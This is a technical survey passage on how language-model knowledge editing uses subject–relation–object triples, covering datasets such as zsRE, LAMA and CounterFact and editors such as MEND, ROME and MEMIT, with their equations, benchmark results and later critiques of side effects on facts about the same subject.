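# Subject–relation–object triples as the unit of knowledge in language-model editing

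## Facts as triples, from knowledge bases to the first editors (to 2021)

A language model is a program that learns to predict words from a large body of text. In doing so it picks up many facts, such as the city where the Space Needle stands or the sport that made Michael Jordan famous. Some of what it learns is wrong or goes out of date. Knowledge editing tries to change a single fact in a trained model without retraining it. Most researchers in the field write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle), and an edit usually replaces the object. The format came from databases, but the first researchers to edit neural networks worked with a much wider mix of material.

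### Triples in knowledge bases

A knowledge base is a collection of machine-readable statements about the world. In *Machine Knowledge*, Weikum, Razniewski and colleagues (2021) trace the idea to Cyc and WordNet, projects of the 1980s and 1990s whose staff wrote the entries by hand, which kept the collections small. In the 2000s researchers began to extract statements automatically from web pages, and by 2021 the largest public collections, including Wikidata, held millions of entities (people, places, songs, companies) and hundreds of millions to billions of statements about them. A search engine uses a knowledge base when it answers the query "dylan protest songs" with a list of songs.

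The triple suits this job because every part of it has a fixed identity. Wikidata files place of birth under the code P19, however a sentence phrases it. A query is a triple with one part missing, such as (Dante, born-in, X), and the answer is whatever fills the gap. Users can also count how many people in the base have a recorded birthplace and how many lack one. An editor can update a fact by overwriting one entry without changing any others. Software can also check new entries against rules. Weikum and colleagues give the example of a record that lists Jeff Bezos as a Grammy winner. A rule that any person who wins a Grammy must be a musician would flag it.

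Even in knowledge bases, a triple alone can leave out useful detail. The same survey gives the years 1965 to 1977 alongside Bob Dylan's marriage to Sara Lownds, and Wikidata lets contributors add such qualifiers to a statement. But language-model research adopted only the three-part core.

### Asking a model for the object, and changing it

A language model has no entry for Michael Jordan. It has weights, millions or billions of numbers that together turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

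$$p(w_1,\ldots,w_N)=\prod_{t} p(w_t \mid w_1,\ldots,w_{t-1})$$

Some models, such as Google's BERT, instead learn to fill in a masked word using the text on both sides. With either kind of model, researchers extract a fact by writing the subject and relation as a prompt and leaving out the object. Given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a decent model puts most of its probability on "basketball", and researchers take that as evidence that the triple (Michael Jordan, plays sport, basketball) is stored somewhere in the weights.

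Editing the answer means making the model output "baseball" instead. This is usually done by parameter editing, which changes the model's weights. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the editor MEMIT, uses this example to explain how to tell a good edit from a bad one.

- **Efficacy** is whether the edit works on the prompt it targeted. At a minimum, the model should now find "baseball" more probable than "basketball" after "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". A stricter version requires "baseball" to beat every other answer.
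- **Generalization** is whether the edit survives rewording. Asked "What is Michael Jordan's sport?", the model should again answer baseball.
- **Specificity**, which many papers call locality, is whether facts that should stay put do so. Kobe Bryant and Magic Johnson should still play basketball.

All three scores are needed to detect trivial solutions. A model that answered "baseball" to every question would score perfectly on the first two, and a lookup table that matched only the exact wording of the prompt would do well on the first and third. Meng and colleagues combine the scores with a harmonic mean, which a single low score lowers sharply. They check fluency separately, because an edited model sometimes repeats "baseball" over and over. None of these measures tests whether other facts about Jordan should change when his sport does.

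### How the triple reached language models

Two datasets did the most to bring triples from knowledge bases into model editing. *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (Levy, Seo and colleagues, 2017) introduced the older one for filling knowledge bases from text, not for editing. It turns each relation into a question. The relation *educated at* becomes "Where did x graduate from?", where x stands for any person. A program that can answer the question from a sentence has found the triple's missing object.

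Crowd workers wrote the questions. Each worker saw four sentences with the subject masked and the answer underlined, and had to write a question that the underlined words would answer in all four. Other workers tested the questions on new sentences, and Levy and colleagues discarded those that failed. They started with 178 Wikidata relations and ended with 1,192 question templates for 120 of them, at a cost of roughly $1,250. Because each template works for every subject of its relation, the set yielded more than 30 million examples. The method was called "zero-shot" because a new relation needed only a new question. On relations absent from training, the system's F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) rose from almost zero to 41%.

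Levy and colleagues defined the answer in the dataset, zsRE for short, as a set, which allowed a wider range of answers than the dataset's later use would suggest. For the occupation of Steve Jobs, the set drawn from one sentence is businessman, inventor and industrial designer. The set could also be empty, and they built over two million examples in which the sentence does not answer the question.

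The second dataset used triples to test what a language model knows. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) proposed that a model knows the fact (Dante, born-in, Florence) if it can fill the blank in "Dante was born in ___". The largest part of their test, LAMA, used 41 relations from Wikidata, with up to 1,000 facts and one hand-written sentence template for each relation. Smaller parts drew on a set of birth and death records, the common-sense collection ConceptNet, and 305 reading-comprehension questions rewritten as fill-in-the-blank sentences.

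The test had several restrictions for convenience. The answer had to be a single token, because comparing longer answers complicates decoding, and the blank was always the object. Petroni and colleagues acknowledged these restrictions. They also acknowledged that a different template could give a different score, so they regarded their results as a lower bound on what a model knows.

The headline result was that the largest BERT model, with no extra training, put the right object first for 32.3% of the Wikidata facts. A conventional system that extracted triples from text, with generous help in matching names, managed 33.8%. The breakdown by type of relation is more telling, and it looks like this:

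| Type of relation | Relations tested | Always guessing common objects | Extraction system | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one (capital of) | 2 | 1.8% | 10.0% | 74.5% |
| Many-to-one | 23 | 23.9% | 33.8% | 34.2% |
| Many-to-many | 16 | 22.0% | 36.7% | 24.3% |

So the high figure depends on two relations. For relations where a subject can have several objects, BERT barely beat a baseline that ignores the subject and ranks objects by how often they occur with the relation. Petroni and colleagues also warned that the model might get answers right from words that tend to appear together, without understanding the sentence.

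Part of the trouble is the scoring. For "Birds have ___", LAMA expected "feathers", but BERT's first choice was "wings". Petroni and colleagues removed other known correct answers before ranking, but that helps only if the data contain them. *Common Sense Beyond English* (2021) makes the same criticism, using the example of birds having legs and eyes. Other researchers added negation, distracting words and paraphrases to the LAMA format. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) reviews this work and also objects that fill-in-the-blank prompts can understate what newer models recall.

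### What the first editors edited

The work that led to knowledge editing started with images. In *Editable Neural Networks*, Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020) aimed to correct a single mistake in any neural network, such as labeling an image of a bird as a plane. They express an edit as the condition that the desired label must score at least as high as every other label. The editor adjusts the weights in small steps until the condition holds. Their contribution was a way to train the network beforehand so that these adjustments do little harm elsewhere.

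They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, by giving 1,000 test images random new labels, one edit at a time. With ordinary training, an edit shifted the error rate on the whole test set by 1.77 percentage points on average. With the special training and the same editing method, the shift fell to 0.86 points, and every edit succeeded. They then tested German-to-English translation, where an edit consists of a German sentence, the desired English translation, and the alternatives that translation must outrank. Neither task involves subjects or relations, but they already used two of the three measures, calling them reliability and locality. Their third requirement was efficiency. They also explained that a plain lookup table of corrections would fail when a sentence was paraphrased or an object was photographed from a new angle.

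De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, applied model editing to facts. In their example, a model asked for the capital of Namibia answers "Namibia" instead of "Windhoek". This fact could easily be written as a triple, but their unit is an input $x$, the model's current prediction $y$ and the preferred alternative $a$, and the input can be any text. They tested edits on questions for the model BART and on claims that a version of BERT labels true or false.

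Their method, KnowledgeEditor, is a second neural network $g$ with its own weights $\phi$. It reads the three pieces of text, together with the gradient (the direction in which ordinary training would push the weights), and outputs a change to the first model's weights $\theta$. Training the editor means solving

$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{\hat{x}\in\mathcal{P}^x}\mathcal{L}(\theta';\hat{x},a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal{C}(\theta,\theta',f;\mathcal{O}^x)\le m,\qquad \theta'=\theta+g(x,y,a;\phi)$$

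Optimizing the sum trains the model $f$ to give the new answer on the input and its paraphrases $\mathcal{P}^x$. The constraint keeps the model's predictions on other inputs $\mathcal{O}^x$ from changing by more than a margin $m$. The training objective therefore includes both generalization and specificity, and no one has to mark which words name the subject.

A triple edit always names a replacement for the old fact, but an edit to a claim-verification model only changes its verdict on a claim. For example, the fact-checking dataset FEVER includes the claim "The Lion belongs to the genus Vulpes". An edit can switch the model's verdict on this claim from true to false, but it doesn't supply the correct genus.

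Later in 2021, *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues) moved further from triples and made the method practical for large models. For a weight matrix of size $d\times d$, a network that maps gradients to edits would need $d^2$ inputs, and $d$ can be around 10,000. But the gradient for a single token is the product of two vectors of length $d$. The paper's editor, MEND, transforms those two vectors and multiplies them back together, so it needs only $2d$ inputs.

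The researchers tested MEND on zsRE questions, FEVER claims and Wikipedia passages. For the Wikipedia passages, the goal of each edit was to make the model continue a passage with a particular sequence of ten tokens. These sequences were sampled from a small language model and did not have to be true. An edit generalized if the model gave the same continuation after the researchers removed up to half of the passage from the front. On this task, using the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, MEND succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 80% for ordinary fine-tuning (simply training further on the new example) and 1% for KnowledgeEditor. On zsRE questions with an 11-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning nearly matched MEND, at 87% to 89%.

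The FEVER figures need more caution. MEND scored above 99% there, but Mitchell and colleagues chose the new label for each claim at random with equal odds, so in about half the cases it must have matched the verdict the model already gave. Their worked examples also include a failure. After they corrected the president of Mexico to Andrés Manuel López Obrador, the model also named him as vice president.

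*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) set out to measure that kind of slip. It used FEVER, zsRE, Wikidata5m, which does consist of triples, and LeapOfThought, which pairs a claim with something that follows from it. If an edit makes the model label "a viper is a vertebrate" as true, the model should also label "a viper has a brain" as true, but its output on whether vipers are venomous should not change. Earlier work had checked specificity on randomly chosen facts. Hase and colleagues added facts close to the edit but logically independent of it, such as where a chemist studied when the edit concerns her awards. They also tested for changes that should follow from an edit, which later papers call ripple effects.

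Their Wikidata5m examples show that a triple can allow more than one name for its subject and more than one correct object. The chemist appears as both Mary Good and Mary Lowe Good, and the accepted answers for "award received" include the Garvan-Olin Medal and the Arkansas Women's Hall of Fame.

Models of around 100 million parameters gave consistent answers across paraphrases less than 70% of the time, even before any edit. Ordinary optimizers generally beat the learned editors on single updates. When updates came one after another, the learned editors declined most, though Hase and colleagues regained the lead by training their editor on sequences of updates. De Cao's and Mitchell's groups had chosen new answers to questions from a model's own list of likely alternatives. Hase and colleagues found that correcting an answer that is actually wrong is harder, so the earlier success rates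 were inflated.

By this point the same few measures had collected a confusing set of names.

| Work | What an edit changed | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinitsin and colleagues | Image labels, translations | Success rate | A side test on similar images | Drawdown |
| De Cao and colleagues | Answers, verdicts on claims | Success rate | Equivalence accuracy | Retain accuracy |
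| Mitchell and colleagues | Answers, verdicts, continuations | Edit success | Included in edit success | Drawdown |
| Hase and colleagues | Answers, verdicts, objects of triples | Update success, main input | Update success, paraphrase | Retain rate |

SERAC, the successor to MEND, departed furthest from triples. As *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022) describes, it leaves the original model's weights unchanged and adds three parts: a stored list of edits, a scope classifier, and a separate "counterfactual" model. The classifier estimates whether a new input falls under any stored edit. If one applies, the counterfactual model uses that edit and the input to produce the answer; otherwise the original model answers as before. Because a stored edit is just text, it can concern something other than a fact. In one demonstration, an edit changed a dialogue model's sentiment about bananas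 from positive to negative. The survey *Learning from models beyond fine-tuning* (2023) identifies a drawback: SERAC relies heavily on editing datasets to train the classifier and the counterfactual model. Meng and colleagues put its largest test at 75 edits.

A reduced form of zsRE became the standard test. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the editor ROME, defines a fact as a tuple $(s, r, o)$, and ROME's equations depend on knowing where the subject ends in the prompt. The paper's zsRE sample has 10,000 records. Each contains one factual statement, one paraphrase and one unrelated fact, so it measures efficacy, generalization and specificity once each. A record in this format has no field for a related fact such as the viper's brain, and Steve Jobs's three occupations would have to be entered one at a time.

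## How ROME and MEMIT turn a triple into a weight change (2022)

Unlike the editors from 2021, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) requires the subject's words in a prompt to be identified. Meng and colleagues built it to test an idea about where GPT-style models store facts. Under this idea, the subject acts as an address at which the model stores relations and objects. ROME and its successor MEMIT both compute their weight changes on this basis, so the triple became part of the method as well as the format of the data.

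### Tracing a fact through the model

Most of the ROME experiments used GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights in 48 layers. Each layer updates the hidden state $h$ of every token by adding two terms:

$$h_i^{(l)}=h_i^{(l-1)}+a_i^{(l)}+m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $i$ is the token's position and $l$ is the layer. The term $a$ comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The term $m$ comes from the MLP, a small network that processes one token at a time. Attention can't use later tokens, so in "The Space Needle is located in", the hidden state at "Needle" can't depend on the words "is located in".

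Causal tracing measures how much each hidden state contributes to a correct answer. It compares three runs of the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the researchers save every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens. The model loses information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
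3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back one saved hidden state, at one token and one layer, and let the model continue from there.

The probability that the third run wins back is the indirect effect of that hidden state:

$$\mathrm{IE}=P_{\text{restored}}[o]-P_{\text{corrupted}}[o]$$

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run. Restoring a single state at layer 15, on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half the loss. States at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, since the model produces its answer there, but the strong effect at the subject was a new finding.

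They then restored the attention and MLP outputs separately. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighboring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They also restored an early hidden state while holding the MLPs at their corrupted outputs, and the early state lost its effect. Holding attention at its corrupted outputs did not weaken the effect comparably.

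Some facts don't follow these averages. For "Windows Media Player", the first word prompts the model to recall the manufacturer, and for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the word "Electric" hardly matters. For some other facts, no token in the subject is decisive.

From these traces, Meng and colleagues hypothesized that the MLPs in the middle layers store facts. When these MLPs receive a vector that encodes the subject, they output properties that the model has memorized about it. In their account, the outputs add up from layer to layer, and attention in the later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. If so, changing one layer should be enough to change a fact, and ROME tests this prediction.

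### From triple to key and value

An MLP has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the token's hidden state into a vector $k$, and the second, $W$, turns $k$ into the output $Wk$. ROME treats $W$ as a memory, with $k$ as a key and $Wk$ as the value it returns. If the columns of a matrix $K$ are all the keys the layer has learned and the columns of $V$ are their values, then training has made $WK$ as close to $V$ as possible. No one can list these keys and values for a trained model, but the edit only requires the matrix $C=KK^T$, which the researchers estimate by running the model on Wikipedia text.

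Suppose the edit is to move the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris. First, ROME computes a key for the subject. The model generates 50 short random texts $x_j$, and ROME appends "Space Needle" to each and averages the vectors at the last subject token:

$$k_*=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}k(x_j+s)$$

Next, ROME searches for a value. It leaves the weights alone and uses gradient descent to find a vector $z$ that, in place of the MLP's output at the same token, makes the model answer "Paris":

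$$v_*=\arg\min_z\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}-\log P_z[o^*\mid x_j+p]\;+\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z[\,\cdot\mid p']\,\|\,P[\,\cdot\mid p']\big)$$

In the first term, $p$ is the prompt and $o^*$ is the new object. The second term penalizes changes to what the model predicts after $p'$, which is "Space Needle is a". This should keep the model describing the Space Needle as a tower when the edit changes the city it associates with it.

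Finally, ROME writes the pair into the layer. It looks for the matrix $\hat W$ that fits the old keys and values as well as possible while satisfying $\hat Wk_*=v_*$ exactly. The answer has a closed form:

$$\hat W=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T,\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^Tk_*}$$

The original least-squares solution satisfies $WC=VK^T$. Adding the new condition with a Lagrange multiplier $\Lambda$ gives $\hat WC=VK^T+\Lambda k_*^T$. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves $(\hat W-W)C=\Lambda k_*^T$, and multiplying by $C^{-1}$ gives the update. The condition $\hat Wk_*=v_*$ then fixes $\Lambda$. The update is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one.

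A two-dimensional example shows what the update does. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, let the key be $(1,0)$, and let the target value be $(0,1)$. Before the edit the layer returns $(1,0)$ for this key, so $\Lambda=(0,1)-(1,0)=(-1,1)$, and

$$\hat W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

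The edited key now returns $(0,1)$, as intended. The perpendicular key $(0,1)$ still returns $(0,1)$, so the edit would not affect a subject with that key. A nearby key, $(0.6,0.8)$, returned itself before the edit and now returns $(0,1.4)$. Its output has moved by $(-0.6,0.6)$, 60% of the shift at the edited key.

In general, the share of the shift that reaches another key $k$ is

$$\frac{k_*^TC^{-1}k}{k_*^TC^{-1}k_*}$$

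So the edit affects other inputs according to how much their keys overlap with the edited one. The relation does not appear in this expression, because it entered only through the prompt used in the search for $v_*$. "The Space Needle is located in" and "The Space Needle was designed by" produce the same key, so after the edit both receive the vector that ROME optimized to produce "Paris". For the edit to change only the location, the later layers must use this vector to change the answer to the first prompt but not the second. The only prompt about the subject that ROME's objective protects from change is "Space Needle is a".

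### CounterFact

ROME scored well on the zsRE questions, but so did ordinary fine-tuning. The specificity score was especially uninformative. Every editor scored between 23% and 25%, close to the unedited model's 24%, because the test used a random unrelated fact that an edit was unlikely to disturb. Many of the edits were also too easy, as Hase and colleagues had found.

Meng and colleagues therefore built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". They took true triples whose parts all exist in Wikidata and replaced each object with another object of the same relation. Each record has the statement to insert, two paraphrases, prompts for longer texts about the subject, and ten neighborhood prompts about other subjects that have the same relation and original object in Wikidata. If the edit moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, the neighbors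 might be the Louvre and the Champs-Élysées. Neighbors are likely to have keys similar to the edited subject's, so they are a much harder test of specificity than random facts.

On CounterFact, an edit only has to make the new object more probable than the old one, while on neighborhood prompts the old object must remain more probable. The following scores are percentages for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 records, and the overall score is their harmonic mean.

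| Editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

All of these editors could insert the false fact, but only ROME did so without failing on paraphrases or changing facts about neighboring subjects. After the Pierre Curie edit, MEND also changed the physicist Robert Millikan's field to medicine, while ROME did not. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from edited models. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's texts as more consistent with the new fact than those from limited fine-tuning, but they found ROME's somewhat less fluent.

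But CounterFact tests only one of the two ways an edit can change other facts. Its neighborhood prompts keep the relation and change the subject, which also changes the key. It has no prompts that keep the subject and change the relation, where ROME's equations predict unintended changes.

### Thousands of edits at once

ROME inserts one fact at a time. When Meng and colleagues applied it repeatedly to GPT-J, it worked well for about ten edits and was already degrading at 32. MEMIT inserts a whole batch together. It drops ROME's exact condition and minimizes a sum of squared errors over the old associations and the $u$ new ones:

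$$\min_{\hat W}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\hat Wk_i-m_i\|^2+\sum_{i=n+1}^{n+u}\|\hat Wk_i-m_i\|^2$$

Here $m_i$ is the value for key $k_i$. With the new keys as the columns of $K_1$ and the new values as the columns of $M_1$, the change in the weights is

$$\Delta=RK_1^T\,(C_0+K_1K_1^T)^{-1},\qquad R=M_1-WK_1$$

$R$ holds the errors that the old weights make on the new facts. $C_0$ is the same kind of matrix as ROME's $C$, multiplied by a constant that sets how strongly the update preserves old associations.

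MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers. In GPT-J, these are layers 3 to 8, chosen using causal tracing. MEMIT first finds a hidden state at layer 8 that would make the model produce the new object. It then edits the layers in order, closing a sixth of the gap between the current state and this target at layer 3, a fifth of what remains at layer 4, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest. After editing each layer, it recomputes the hidden states, because a change in one layer alters the inputs to the next.

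After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT had 98.9% efficacy, 88.6% generalization and 73.7% specificity. The unedited model had 83.5% specificity. Applying ROME repeatedly gave about 50% on all three measures. Fine-tuning reached 99.4% efficacy, but the model's text became badly repetitive. MEMIT handled mixtures of two relations about as well as each one alone. Some relations were harder to edit than others, and every editor struggled with the sport an athlete plays, the relation used in the MEMIT paper's Michael Jordan example.

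The batch has to satisfy one rule, which Meng and colleagues write as a condition on the set of edits:

$$\mathcal{E}=\{(s_i,r_i,o_i)\}\quad\text{such that no } i,j \text{ have } s_i=s_j,\ r_i=r_j,\ o_i\neq o_j$$

A MEMIT batch can't assign two different objects to the same subject and relation, so it can't make Michael Jordan play both baseball and soccer. This condition is meant to keep out contradictions, but it also excludes cases where a relation correctly has several objects, which later benchmarks took up. It doesn't prevent every conflict in the least-squares problem either. MEMIT, like ROME, computes its keys from the subject alone, so edits to Jordan's sport and birthplace satisfy the condition but still share a key.

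Consider a simplified case with one layer and no old associations to protect. If $n$ edits share the key $k$ and ask for the values $m_1,\ldots,m_n$, minimizing $\sum_j\|\hat Wk-m_j\|^2$ gives

$$\hat Wk=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}m_j$$

When edits share a key, the layer returns the average of their values. In the two-dimensional example, requesting $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ under the same key gives $(0,0)$, which matches neither. The effect should usually be milder, because each value equals the layer's current output plus a push toward the new object. If two edits share a key, each fact gets half its push, and if ten do, each gets a tenth. Some edits could survive this if their push was stronger than necessary. Protecting the old associations weakens the push further. When ROME applies the edits one at a time, the second overwrites the first by making the key return the second edit's value.

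### Several edits to one subject

CounterFact could not reveal this problem, since its subjects average only 1.1 records each and none has more than four. *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) tests for it with two sets of counterfactual edits that are identical except that every subject is different in one set and all edits share a single subject in the other. MEMIT's success rate hardly changes with batch size when the subjects differ, but with a shared subject it drops sharply at a batch of two and falls below 50% at ten. The shared subject must cause this difference, since the relations and objects are the same in both sets, and the steady decline is what averaging would produce.

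Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, found the same weakness in more realistic data. Their benchmark has 4,503 subjects with an average of 4.9 facts each, so a test can edit both where an athlete plays and his citizenship. They compared six editors on three models, using either the same subject for every edit or a different subject for each. ROME, MEMIT and PMET, a third editor of the same family, did much worse when the edits shared a subject. Fine-tuning and MEND showed little difference, though they were weaker editors to begin with.

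To test whether later edits damage earlier ones, Duan and colleagues ran sequences in which the first and last edits concerned either the same subject or different subjects. The first edit scored much lower when the last one had the same subject. They also compared the keys of pairs of MEMIT edits. When both facts were about one subject, the cosine similarity of the keys was close to 1, and the first fact was much less likely to persist than when the subjects differed. Together with the controlled swap in *MEMIT-Merge*, this comparison is strong evidence that the shared key causes the damage. The comparison alone would not settle the cause, because two facts about one person are related in other ways too.

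In an initial experiment, Duan and colleagues kept the total number of MEMIT edits fixed and raised the number per subject from one to three. Efficacy and generalization fell, but neighborhood specificity and perplexity (a measure of how well the model predicts ordinary text) stayed the same, so checking only those two measures would have missed the interference.

### Other facts about the same subject

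A single edit can also change the model's answers about unrelated facts. In *Relation Also Knows* (2025), Liu, Liu and colleagues give the example of the soccer player Marco Reus. After ROME changes his citizenship to Britain, the model gives British-themed answers about his wife and other unrelated matters. To measure this, they added prompts to CounterFact that pair the same subject with an unrelated relation, which the dataset lacked. The model passes if the correct object stays more probable than the newly inserted one. Because they built the prompts from answers the model already gave, an unedited model scores 100%.

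ROME scored 41.1% on GPT-2 XL, 48.5% on GPT-J and 53.6% on Llama-2. In more than half of the GPT-2 XL tests, then, the model ranked the inserted object as the better answer to an unrelated question. MEND, which does much worse than ROME on neighboring subjects, scored 85.6% on GPT-2 XL and 99.2% on GPT-J. How specific ROME's edits appear therefore depends on which part of the triple a test holds fixed.

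Liu and colleagues tried a different key. Their editor, RETS, works at the last token of the relation, where the model has already read the subject too, and in a later layer (36 instead of 18 or so in GPT-2 XL). It includes a constraint meant to protect other subjects. These are the results on GPT-2 XL, in percent:

| Editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Same relation, other subjects | Same subject, other relations |
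|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 76.0 | 41.1 |
| RETS | 100.0 | 71.5 | 68.6 | 78.5 |
| RETS without the subject constraint | 100.0 | 67.2 | 35.1 | 86.9 |

RETS nearly doubles the score in the last column but loses 25 points of generalization, and its text is less fluent. Without the constraint, changing the key's position mostly protects other relations, but the model now gives the new object for other subjects too. Averaged over the four measures, RETS scores about one point higher than ROME on GPT-2 XL and Llama-2 and one point lower on GPT-J.

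It is hard to tell what a real model's facts have in common, because no one knows everything the model learned. Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, avoided this problem by training small GPT-2-style models only on invented facts. The invented world had 200 entities and 50 relations, each with five interchangeable names, and every training sentence consisted of a subject token, a relation token and an object token. In one version of this world, any two entities were equally likely to be linked, while in the other a few entities had many links and most had few, as in real knowledge bases. The models learned over 99% of the facts.

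They then edited single facts with ROME and checked for which other facts the model still gave its original answer. They also measured how much each update changed the layer's output for other keys, which corresponds to the 60% in the two-dimensional example.

| Links between entities | Layers | Kept, same relation | Kept, same subject | Shift, same relation | Shift, same subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
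| Even | 6 | 99.96% | 57.2% | 3.8 | 19.2 |
| Even | 12 | 99.75% | 39.6% | 5.3 | 8.4 |
| Even | 24 | 99.05% | 35.9% | 5.7 | 7.3 |
| Uneven | 6 | 99.86% | 47.6% | 3.1 | 6.4 |
| Uneven | 12 | 99.93% | 24.8% | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| Uneven | 24 | 99.80% | 16.5% | 4.7 | 5.9 |

Almost all facts that share the edited relation survive the edit, but most facts that share the subject do not. This asymmetry closely fits the absence of the relation from ROME's key. But the size of the shift can't fully explain the damage, because in the 24-layer models the update shifts both groups by similar amounts and still damages almost only the facts about the subject. Among those facts, the ones with relations similar to the edited one were damaged more, so what the later layers do with the changed value also matters.

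In the uneven world, edits to heavily linked subjects did more damage overall, with a rank correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 between the number of links and the loss of accuracy. This is partly because a subject with more facts has more facts that an edit can damage. Takahashi and colleagues also note that their one-token names are simpler than real names, which the model has to assemble from several tokens.

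### Editing from the relation side

If a model stored a triple as one unit, it shouldn't matter which part an editor changes. Wei, Yu and colleagues tested this in *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective* (2023) with RaKE, a benchmark that adds relation prompts to the CounterFact records. One record replaces Lyon's twin city, Beirut, with Manila. The usual edit trains the model to complete "What is the twin city of Lyon? It is" with "Manila". The relation-side edit expresses the same triple but trains the model to complete "The relation between Lyon and Manila is" with "twin city".

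After ROME's relation-side edits, GPT-J gave the new relation a higher probability than the old in 100% of cases, but when asked for the object, it preferred the new one only 31% of the time. An unedited GPT-J already prefers the new object in about 16% of CounterFact cases, so the relation edits had little effect on the object. For MEMIT, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, report 100% on the relation and 19% on the object.

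In the opposite direction, ROME's ordinary edits to GPT-2 XL produced an average probability gap of only 0.17 points on the relation prompts, compared with 86.7 after an edit aimed at the relation. The relation prompts still scored 96% after the ordinary edits, but a high score is easy to reach without a working edit. Knowledge Neurons, an editor that got the object right in only 30% of cases, scored 83% on the same prompts.

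Wei and colleagues conclude that models store entities and relations separately. Their results show that an edit to one prompt form does not carry over to the other, but there is a simpler explanation. ROME's objective raises the probability of the words it targets. An edit that targets "twin city" does not train the model to produce "Manila", so it would be surprising if the model did so after the edit. Questions about the relation between two cities are also rare in ordinary text, and the model may treat them as a different task.

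The 2024 study also repeated causal tracing on 1,207 statements, this time adding noise to the relation. The strong effects appeared in higher MLP layers and in the middle and upper attention layers, not just in the MLPs that ROME edits. Liu and colleagues ran a similar trace and attributed the larger role to the MLPs. In their GPT-2 XL results, the last relation token had an average effect of 2.23%, and no other position exceeded 0.06%. But that token was also the last in the prompt, a position where Meng and colleagues had already found strong effects, which they considered unsurprising. On Llama-2, the last relation token's average effect was only 0.06%. There is good evidence that relations matter somewhere other than the subject token, but weaker evidence for exactly where.

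### What the triple made testable

Despite these problems, the triple let Meng and colleagues run an unusually precise experiment. It identifies the subject, whose words causal tracing corrupts. Scoring an edit requires a definite wrong answer to compare with the right one, and another object of the same relation can serve as that answer. A database query finds similar subjects for checking whether the edit affects them too. The triple thus turned a vague claim that models store facts in their middle layers into a testable prediction that a particular change to one matrix would alter one fact, hold up under paraphrase and leave similar subjects unaffected. This prediction mostly held on CounterFact. Edits also worked best at the last subject token and in the middle layers, with generalization peaking at layer 18, close to the layers that tracing had identified.

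*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) weakens the last part of this argument. It reports that causal tracing does not indicate which layer is best to edit, and suggests that an edit in one layer can override information in another. A successful edit at layer 18 therefore doesn't prove that the model stored the fact there. The paper acknowledges that tracing helped reveal the role of the last subject token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. The experiment therefore supports the claim about the token better than the claim about the layer, and it did not test whether the key needs to include the relation.

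Meng and colleagues present ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, not as a practical way to update them. They had not examined logical, spatial or numerical knowledge, and they note that each edit works in one direction only, so changing the reversed statement takes a second edit. The MEMIT paper repeats this limit in its closing discussion and says that its directional triples do not cover spatial or temporal reasoning, mathematical, linguistic or procedural knowledge, or even symmetric relations.

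The ROME paper warns that after a successful edit, the model generates plausible new claims with no evidence behind them. After the edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine.

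## Subjects with several names and relations with several answers (from 2023)

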